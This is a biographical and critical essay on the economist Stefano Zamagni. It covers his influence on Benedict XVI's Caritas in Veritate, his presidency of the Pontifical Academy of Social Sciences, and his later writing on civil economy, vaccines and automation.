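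Benedict therefore wants companies, public enterprises and mutual or social businesses to operate in the same market with equal opportunities. In paragraph 46 he describes a broad area between profit-making companies and non-profits, which includes ordinary companies that support poor countries, companies' charitable foundations, the "so-called 'civil economy'" and the Economy of Communion. He cares more about whether a business treats profit as a means to human and social ends than about its legal form or whether it pays dividends. He still hopes that every country will find suitable legal and tax rules for such firms.

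Much of this was already in Zamagni's work. In *Stefano Zamagni* he had said that the third sector should compete alongside the market instead of living on assistance, and that the state should ensure real competition. He also defended the Economy of Communion against people who called its founders deluded, saying that according to the economic theory of the time, cooperatives should never have come into existence either. The Holy See Press Office (2013) summarises his 2007 book as a case for an economic space based on solidarity within the market, not outside or against it. Benedict's three "logics" of contract, politics and gift also resemble Zamagni's three principles.

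The resemblance is strong, but Benedict had other sources. He credits John Paul II with the idea of a system made up of market, state and civil society. He also blurs Zamagni's distinction between reciprocity and pure gift, switching freely between "reciprocity", "gratuitousness" and "unconditional gift". Paragraph 46 groups civil economy with corporate foundations, though Zamagni dismissed corporate philanthropy as cosmetic in his e-mail to Nuti that July. If Zamagni drafted the paragraph, somebody else probably widened its scope.

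### The press conference of 7 July 2009

The Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa di presentazione dell'enciclica del Santo Padre Benedetto XVI* (2009) contains the speeches of all four presenters. Archbishop Giampaolo Crepaldi, until then the Council's secretary, said that Benedict had sketched a "civil economy of gift or reciprocity", so Zamagni's vocabulary had spread within the Council.

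Zamagni took Benedict to be rejecting the belief that only people who maximise profit are real entrepreneurs, while everyone else belongs to "the social". But he also warned that social spending cannot last if it ignores limited resources, because people must produce before they can distribute.

He then distinguished solidarity, which lets unequal people become equal, from fraternity, which lets equal people be different. Taxes might pay for every child's schooling, for instance, while families and associations remain free to run different kinds of school. Zamagni thought people had been right to fight hard for solidarity in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but that people would want to leave a society that had only solidarity.

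He named three structural causes of the financial crisis. First, he said, most Western countries had since the mid-1970s made their pension promises depend on the returns from new financial instruments. Finance then needed a growing share of economic output, so managers chased stock options and marketers pushed people to buy things they could not afford. Second, popular culture had made efficiency the final test of economic life and turned greed into a civic virtue. The third cause was cultural and partly concerned a contradiction in capitalism, which in his view promises freedom and equality before the law while its main institution, the firm, depends on hierarchy.

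The argument about pensions fits the United States and Britain better than Italy, France or Germany, which paid most pensions out of current contributions. The argument about hierarchy explains even less. By Zamagni's own account, firms had been hierarchical for three centuries, so hierarchy cannot explain why the crisis came in 2008. The hierarchy argument also differs from Benedict's view that individuals, not the market as an instrument, must answer for the damage.

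Zamagni ended with four proposals, which he presented as his own opinion. He wanted a second UN assembly for civil society, a UN socio-economic security council, world organisations for migration and the environment modelled on the World Trade Organization, and a reformed International Monetary Fund to deal with a global currency and reserves.

The security council attracted the most attention. Benedict had called for a world political authority, and reporters wanted to know what that meant. Zamagni answered that the pope did not want a "super-state", as Wooden (2009) reported in *Moral Values Part of Economic Recovery*. He said the UN had a council for military affairs and asked why it should not have one for the economy. He thought such a council might have sooner resolved the food crisis of 2007 and 2008, when grain prices tripled even though supply had risen. Crepaldi said the Vatican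 had no concrete plan of its own.

The example shows why someone might want such a council, but Zamagni did not say in his speech who would sit on it, whether any member would have a veto, or what it could order a government to do. A council without power over grain exports could have done little about grain prices.

### Critics and replies

Kishore Jayabalan, who directed the Rome office of the free-market Acton Institute and had once worked for the Council, raised a related objection in a blog post also titled *Caritas in Veritate*. Jayabalan (2009) asked why anyone would copy the existing Security Council, which many people considered ineffective at keeping the peace. The presenters replied that they meant "governance" and not a world government, or that the UN was the only body available, but neither answer satisfied him. He also doubted whether the Church could criticise an economy morally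 while disclaiming technical knowledge of it.

When a French journalist suggested that the encyclical was anti-liberal and anti-capitalist, Zamagni denied it, saying that the Franciscans had had a form of market economy in Italy long before anyone spoke of capitalism. The next day, in Vatican Radio's *Surprise as Pope says Globalisation is Not Always Negative* (2009), he called Benedict's defence of the market economy one of the encyclical's surprising points. He was right that Benedict does not oppose markets. But in paragraph 40 Benedict criticises firms that answer almost exclusively to their investors, so the journalist had a point about capitalism in its usual form.

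Nuti had ended his first blog post on the encyclical by suggesting concrete actions. Zamagni replied by e-mail that the Church should not propose such measures because doing so would violate the separation of religion and politics as Rawls and Jürgen Habermas understood it. This is a reasonable defence of the pope, and it explains why Zamagni had offered his four proposals in his own name. But when Nuti published the e-mail, he complained that paragraph 46 expressed only a hope and gave readers little information. Even if the pope was right to hold back, Zamagni, as an economist, should have supplied the details.

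Zamagni was also careless with evidence that mattered to his case. Benedict warns in paragraph 45 that people can abuse the word "ethical" and asks for a sound criterion. Yet in his 2011 interview with the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, Zamagni repeated the 20 per cent figure for ethical finance that Nuti had questioned, still without defining the term or citing a source.

His reading of the encyclical still seems to have been influential in the Vatican. On 28 July 2009 Cardinal Tarcisio Bertone, the Vatican's secretary of state, presented the encyclical to the Italian Senate. The headings of his speech, in Bertone (2009), *Presentación en el Senado de Italia de la Caritas in veritate*, are about "obsolete dichotomies", fraternity, gift in the economy and the remote causes of the crisis, in that order. Zamagni had covered the same subjects in the same order in a speech three weeks earlier.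 Bertone may have used Zamagni's speech, or both men may have worked from shared notes.

### The charity agency

Zamagni was a public official at the time, serving from 2007 to 2012 as president of the Agenzia per le ONLUS in Milan. ONLUS is a tax status that Italy introduced in 1997 for non-profit organisations with a social purpose. The agency could issue guidance, give opinions and carry out inspections, but the tax authorities kept the register. His English CV calls it the "Italian Charity Commission", which somewhat overstates its powers, since the Charity Commission for England and Wales keeps its own register and can remove trustees.

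In his e-mail to Nuti, Zamagni wrote that he was fighting the non-profit approach "now also in an institutional role". He objected to the subordinate role that the approach gave social organisations, which explains an otherwise odd remark from the head of a non-profit regulator. In 2011 he compared a healthy economy to a sea with many kinds of fish. He also argued that a country with only one type of firm lacks economic democracy, just as a one-party state lacks political democracy. The comparison with a one-party state is weak, because such a state bans its rivals, whereas Western countries allow cooperatives. He argued more convincingly that laws designed for ordinary companies can hold other firms back. He cited a February 2009 resolution in which the European Parliament asked governments to adapt their laws and competition rules to social enterprises.

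In 2011 he edited the *Libro bianco sul Terzo Settore*, a White Book on the third sector, and co-edited a history of the sector since Italian unification. Italy then had separate laws for volunteer groups, social cooperatives, associations and ONLUS. In 2012 Mario Monti's government closed the agency, by then renamed the Agenzia per il Terzo Settore, and transferred its functions to the labour ministry. A new code brought most of the rules together in 2017, though it is hard to say how much the White Book contributed. In 2018 Zamagni became a member of the National Council of the Third Sector, which advises the ministry.

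### Prize and Academy membership, 2013

In April 2013 the Centesimus Annus foundation, which promotes Catholic social teaching, awarded its first "Economy and Society" prize. Zamagni won for his 2007 book *L'economia del bene comune* and shared the prize with the Spanish Jesuit Julio Martínez, according to Vatican Radio's *"Economy and Society" award announced by the Centesimus Annus—Pro Pontifice Foundation* (2013). The Holy See Press Office said the first winners would help define the character of the prize.

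On 9 November Pope Francis appointed Zamagni an ordinary member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. He had joined the academy's steering committee in 1994, the year John Paul II founded it, and he became its president in 2019.

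## President of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, 2019 to 2023, and work since

Pope Francis named Zamagni president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences on 27 March 2019. He succeeded Margaret Archer, a British sociologist who had led it since 2014, and was the second economist to hold the post. The first was Edmond Malinvaud, who had taken part in the 1990 seminar that Zamagni helped organise.

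The official notice contained small errors. The Portuguese version that the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, or IHU (2019), published dates his membership of the academy to 9 April 2013, although the Holy See announced it only that November. The Italian news agency AgenSIR (2019) repeated another error, which made him "vice-director of the senior adjunct professor" at the Johns Hopkins campus, evidently because someone had combined two of his posts.

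### How the academy works

The academy brings together economists, sociologists, lawyers and political scientists to study questions that matter to Catholic social teaching. It gives the Church research to draw on but does not write doctrine. According to an undated description by the Holy See, the pope appoints between 20 and 40 members for their competence, whatever their religion. Clerical Whispers' *Leading Chinese political philosopher, Ratzinger scholar named to pontifical academy* (2023) gives their term as ten years. The academy holds plenary sessions for all its members and smaller workshops that also include invited outsiders. It is based in the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican gardens.

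The pope also appoints the president, a scholar who chairs the academy, and the chancellor, a cleric who directs its permanent office and holds the same post at the older Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Chancellors can serve much longer than presidents. Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, an Argentine, had been chancellor of both academies since 1998, and Zamagni was the fourth president of the social-science academy to work with him.

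This makes it hard to say how much of the academy's programme was Zamagni's own. When the Vatican announced a symposium on the future of work in October 2019, for example, it named Sánchez Sorondo but not Zamagni. But the two men knew each other well and had edited a volume together in 2017 on the integration of marginalised people. Zamagni had also written papers for the academy's proceedings on unemployment, migration and human trafficking, so he knew the institution better than most new presidents would.

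### The nation-state

Five weeks after his appointment, the academy held a three-day plenary session on nations and states. Archer and her colleagues had almost certainly chosen the subject, since five weeks is too short to prepare an international conference. The academy wanted to understand why supranational institutions had grown stronger after the Second World War and why a backlash had followed. Mirus (2019), in *The Pontifical Academy’s assessment of the “growing threat of a nationalist revival”*, was wary of the premise, describing the revival as something the academy "sees". The academy later published a volume on the nation-state.

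The pope made the fullest argument on record from the session. Francis (2019), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Session*, began with an image from Thomas Aquinas. The Seine remains the same river although its water changes, because it keeps its source and bed. Likewise, a people remains the same through its place, laws and way of life as its members change. Francis added that successive waves of migrants had formed every nation. It follows that newcomers joining a people do not end its identity, provided they come to share its way of life.

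He then argued that a single state can no longer secure the common good of its own population, because problems such as climate change, modern slavery and war cross borders. In his view, states should keep the tasks they can manage themselves, but nations that share a clearly identified common good need an authority, set up by law and by agreement, to pursue it. He wanted every state to have equal rights and obligations in such bodies, so that powerful countries could not impose their own views.

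Zamagni's proposal for a UN socio-economic security council had left open whether any member would have a veto. Equal rights would seem to rule one out, which is fairer to small countries but gives large ones less reason to join. Francis did not explain who would decide that a common good had been "clearly identified", and governments often disagree about this. They may all accept that climate change is a common problem but disagree over which of them should cut emissions first.

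Reporters were more interested in what Francis said about migrants. America (2019) led its account with his statement that they do not threaten a nation's culture. He also said that countries should welcome, protect, promote and integrate migrants, that migrants should integrate without having to give up their own history, and that governments may regulate arrivals prudently. Zamagni had headed a Catholic migration agency for eight years and had published an article in 2000 whose title called for a move from integrating migrants to acknowledging diversity. In the speech, Francis credited him only with courteous opening words and with agreeing to preside.

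Zamagni, who had published a short book on prudence in 2015, also discussed it that month in an interview with L'Osservatore Romano, the Vatican's newspaper. He told Monda (2019) that Italians mistake prudence for a brake, when it is the virtue that lets people see ahead and so move forward. This is close to the word's older meaning of practical wisdom, which had little to do with caution.

### The pandemic and the poor

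On 5 February 2020, weeks before Italy went into lockdown, the academy held a workshop on new forms of solidarity, where the American economist Jeffrey Sachs gave a talk, *Restoring the Ethical Foundations of Economics* (2020).

Zamagni's most widely visible publication as president was *The moment to see the poor*, an editorial in *Science* on 17 April 2020 (von Braun, Zamagni and Sánchez Sorondo 2020). He wrote it with Sánchez Sorondo and Joachim von Braun, a development economist at Bonn who was president of the Academy of Sciences. *The moment to see the poor* argued that the pandemic had exposed existing inequalities and put poor people at the greatest risk, in rich countries as well as poor ones. It also argued that until there were drugs and a vaccine, everybody had to cooperate with others while isolating from them, which wealthy people could do fairly easily but people crowded into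 slums and refugee camps could not.

The three signed the editorial jointly, so nobody can attribute particular sentences to Zamagni. But infectious disease suits his idea of the common good better than most of his own examples. Suppose three-quarters of a city's people can stay at home and do so, while the rest live in crowded housing where each infected person infects two more. Cases will keep rising in the crowded districts, and anyone in contact with people from those districts will remain at risk. The wealthier residents therefore have a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to pay for safer housing or sick leave. The selfish reason is weaker once a good vaccine exists, because people who can get it depend much less on their neighbours.

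In April 2021 Zamagni told Piana (2021), of Vatican News, that five pharmaceutical companies were holding the world in checkmate by preventing others from making vaccines under licence. He said that public law should apply instead of private law because billions of lives were at stake. Presumably he meant that governments should be able to override the companies' patents.

The charge was too broad. AstraZeneca had already licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, and world trade rules allowed governments to license a patent without the owner's consent in an emergency. A licence also does little for a factory that lacks the equipment and know-how, which was a serious obstacle with the newer mRNA vaccines. Zamagni had a stronger case when he objected to letting a few private owners decide how quickly the rest of the world could start production.

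### New members and a new chancellor

The academy gained several members during his presidency. Francis appointed Christoph Engel, a German legal scholar, in June 2019, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Christoph Engel has been appointed member of the Pontifical Academy* (2019). The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2020) lists three more appointments on 10 July 2020: the Chilean sociologist Pedro Morandé Court, the Nigerian anthropologist Kokunre Eghafona and Mario Draghi.

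Draghi attracted most of the attention. He had stepped down as president of the European Central Bank the previous year and became Italy's prime minister seven months after the appointment. The pope chose him, as FIRSTonline pointed out at the time.

Other scholars ran some of the academy's events. Justin Farrell, a Yale sociologist, organised a 2021 workshop on truth and "post-truth" in the media, which he described as an inquiry into the philosophical and commercial causes of science denial. Francis appointed him a member of the academy in June 2023, after Zamagni had left.

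In April 2022 Cardinal Peter Turkson replaced Sánchez Sorondo as chancellor of both academies. *Pope Francis taps Cardinal Turkson as chancellor for two Vatican academies* (White, 2022) describes Turkson as a key drafter of *Laudato Si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Zamagni would already have known Turkson, because Turkson headed the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace from 2009 to 2016, while Zamagni was one of its consultors.

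Zamagni turned 80 in January 2023 and left the presidency that spring. His successor, Helen Alford, is a Dominican sister with a Cambridge doctorate in engineering management. She teaches business ethics and Catholic social doctrine in Rome and had been a member of the academy since 2020 (Wooden, 2023, *Pope names Dominican sister to lead Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences*). She already knew Zamagni's work, having co-edited a 2006 book to which he contributed a chapter on the distribution of wealth.

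The date of the handover is slightly uncertain. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2023) announced Alford's appointment on 1 April. GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences* (2025), a reference page on Church offices, listed the same day as the end of Zamagni's term, but the 2026 version gave 20 March. Perhaps the pope made the appointment in March and the Vatican announced it later.

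### The Economy of Francesco

In a letter dated 1 May 2019, the day before his speech on the nation-state, Francis invited young economists and entrepreneurs to Assisi to discuss a different kind of economy. He called the event "Economy of Francesco", after the saint whose name he had taken. The meeting was planned for March 2020, but the pandemic forced the organisers to postpone it. They held it online that November and in person in Assisi in September 2022.

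Bruni directed the academic side. Zamagni seems to have acted mainly as an interpreter of the initiative, and was still doing so in his June 2026 interview with Corriere del Ticino, where he said the pope had meant the phrase as a provocation. According to Zamagni, Francis had realised that universities all over the world teach economics in a theoretically mistaken way because they take too little account of rival approaches. He said the pope wanted to remind people that capitalism is only one way to organise a market economy and that civil economy is another.

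The complaint about teaching is reasonable, and student groups in many countries had made it after the 2008 financial crisis. But Zamagni was attributing to the pope a distinction central to his own work. A person could want more varied economics courses, or an economy kinder to the poor, without believing in a separate civil market.

Zamagni was due to speak on 20 June 2026 at a conference in Sant'Antonino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, on "Francis, the modern economist". The title better describes St Francis's later followers, who wrote about trade and fair prices and promoted the charitable pawnbanks of fifteenth-century Italy. St Francis's own rule forbade the friars to accept money at all. In 2017 Zamagni published an article on traces of civil economy in early modern Franciscan thought.

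### Digital technology and work

Zamagni returned to the subject of machines and jobs in 2018, more than thirty years after his article on the Ricardo effect. That year he published a book in Italian on how, and how much, the "fourth industrial revolution", as the spread of robots and other digital technology is often called, is affecting people. He also edited a collection on job creation during this revolution and wrote a long article for the journal *Recerca* that presents civil economy as a new approach to the market for the same era. In 2020 he edited the academy's volume on the dignity and future of work and contributed a chapter on work in the digital revolution. In 2023 he contributed a chapter on the ethics of "converging technologies" to a book on the future of enterprise from UNIAPAC, an international association of Christian business leaders.

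The academy's volume has the same theme as its symposium of 14 and 15 October 2019. The Holy See Press Office's *The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences holds an international symposium* (2019) said that new technology could improve health, education and productivity and help with climate change, but that automation could also deepen unemployment and inequality, because the growing revenue from technology goes to the owners of capital and not to workers. Zamagni emphasised how society values work. In the 2021 interview he said that today's societies radically undervalue human labour, and that the pope understood this better than anybody.

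His early fixed-wage models help show when the worry about owners' income is justified. In the earlier example, a hundred workers earn 1 unit each and produce 120, of which the owners consume 20. If machines raise output to 150 and the owners still consume 20, the remaining 130 is enough to employ 130 people. If the owners consume the entire gain, taking 50, only the original hundred can be employed. Jobs in this model therefore depend on what the owners do with their income, and high profits are harmless if the owners reinvest them in hiring.

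But the model assumes that firms with money to pay workers will want to hire them. Many people who worry about automation fear that firms will have plenty of money but little use for workers. Civil economy at least addresses this fear directly. Zamagni wants a civil market to provide work for the less skilled, so by his standard a technology that raised output while leaving them without work would be a failure. He had already connected unemployment with civil economy in a 1999 paper for the academy.

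His earlier proposal for tax-funded vouchers for health care and child care is one possible way to pay for the work, since these services need many people. The subtitle of the UNIAPAC chapter suggests another part of his answer, the role of "intermediate bodies", which are the associations, cooperatives, unions and similar groups that stand between individuals and the state. Such groups can bargain over new technology or retrain their members, but they cannot by themselves make up for a large fall in the demand for labour.

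### Books and appearances to 2026

Zamagni continued to publish books as president. *Responsabili*, on how to "civilise" the market, came out in 2019, the year he took office, followed by *Diseguali* ("Unequal") in 2020 and *Prosperità inclusiva* ("Inclusive prosperity") in 2021. An English edition of his microeconomics textbook with Becchetti and Bruni, *The microeconomics of well-being and sustainability*, also appeared in 2020.

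Since leaving the presidency he has continued to teach. The Festival dell'Economia (2024), held in Trento that May, introduced him as professor of civil economy at Bologna, adjunct professor at SAIS Europe and president emeritus of the academy. Since 2016, SAIS Europe has had a professorship in development economics named after him and the economic historian Vera Zamagni, his co-author on several books. He joined the board of the Luigi Sturzo Institute in Rome in 2019. The festival's undated speaker page, *Stefano Zamagni*, lists him as president of the LUMSA Foundation, also in Rome. He joined the board of LUMSA University in 2012.

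Aise's *economia civile*, a news agency notice of 31 October 2026, announced a day-long meeting on the state of civil economy. It was to be held on 2 November at CNEL, the council that advises Italy's government and parliament on the economy and labour. Zamagni was to join CNEL's president, Renato Brunetta, and the rector of LUMSA, Francesco Bonini, in the opening discussion of which economic paradigm could govern the ecological, digital, demographic, social and geopolitical transitions. Bruni and Becchetti were among those due to introduce the day.

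The programme had three sessions, each linked to a planned volume from a research project on intermediate bodies and civil economy. One session treated these bodies as a distinctive feature of the Italian model, and another dealt with the law of social freedoms. The remaining session was to cover newer research, including links with Sen's capabilities, the purpose of firms and what the organisers called the "macro-civil". Work on this last subject is overdue, because Zamagni and his colleagues have written a good deal about cooperatives, welfare services and individual motives, but much less about how an entire civil economy would handle inflation, unemployment or a banking crisis.
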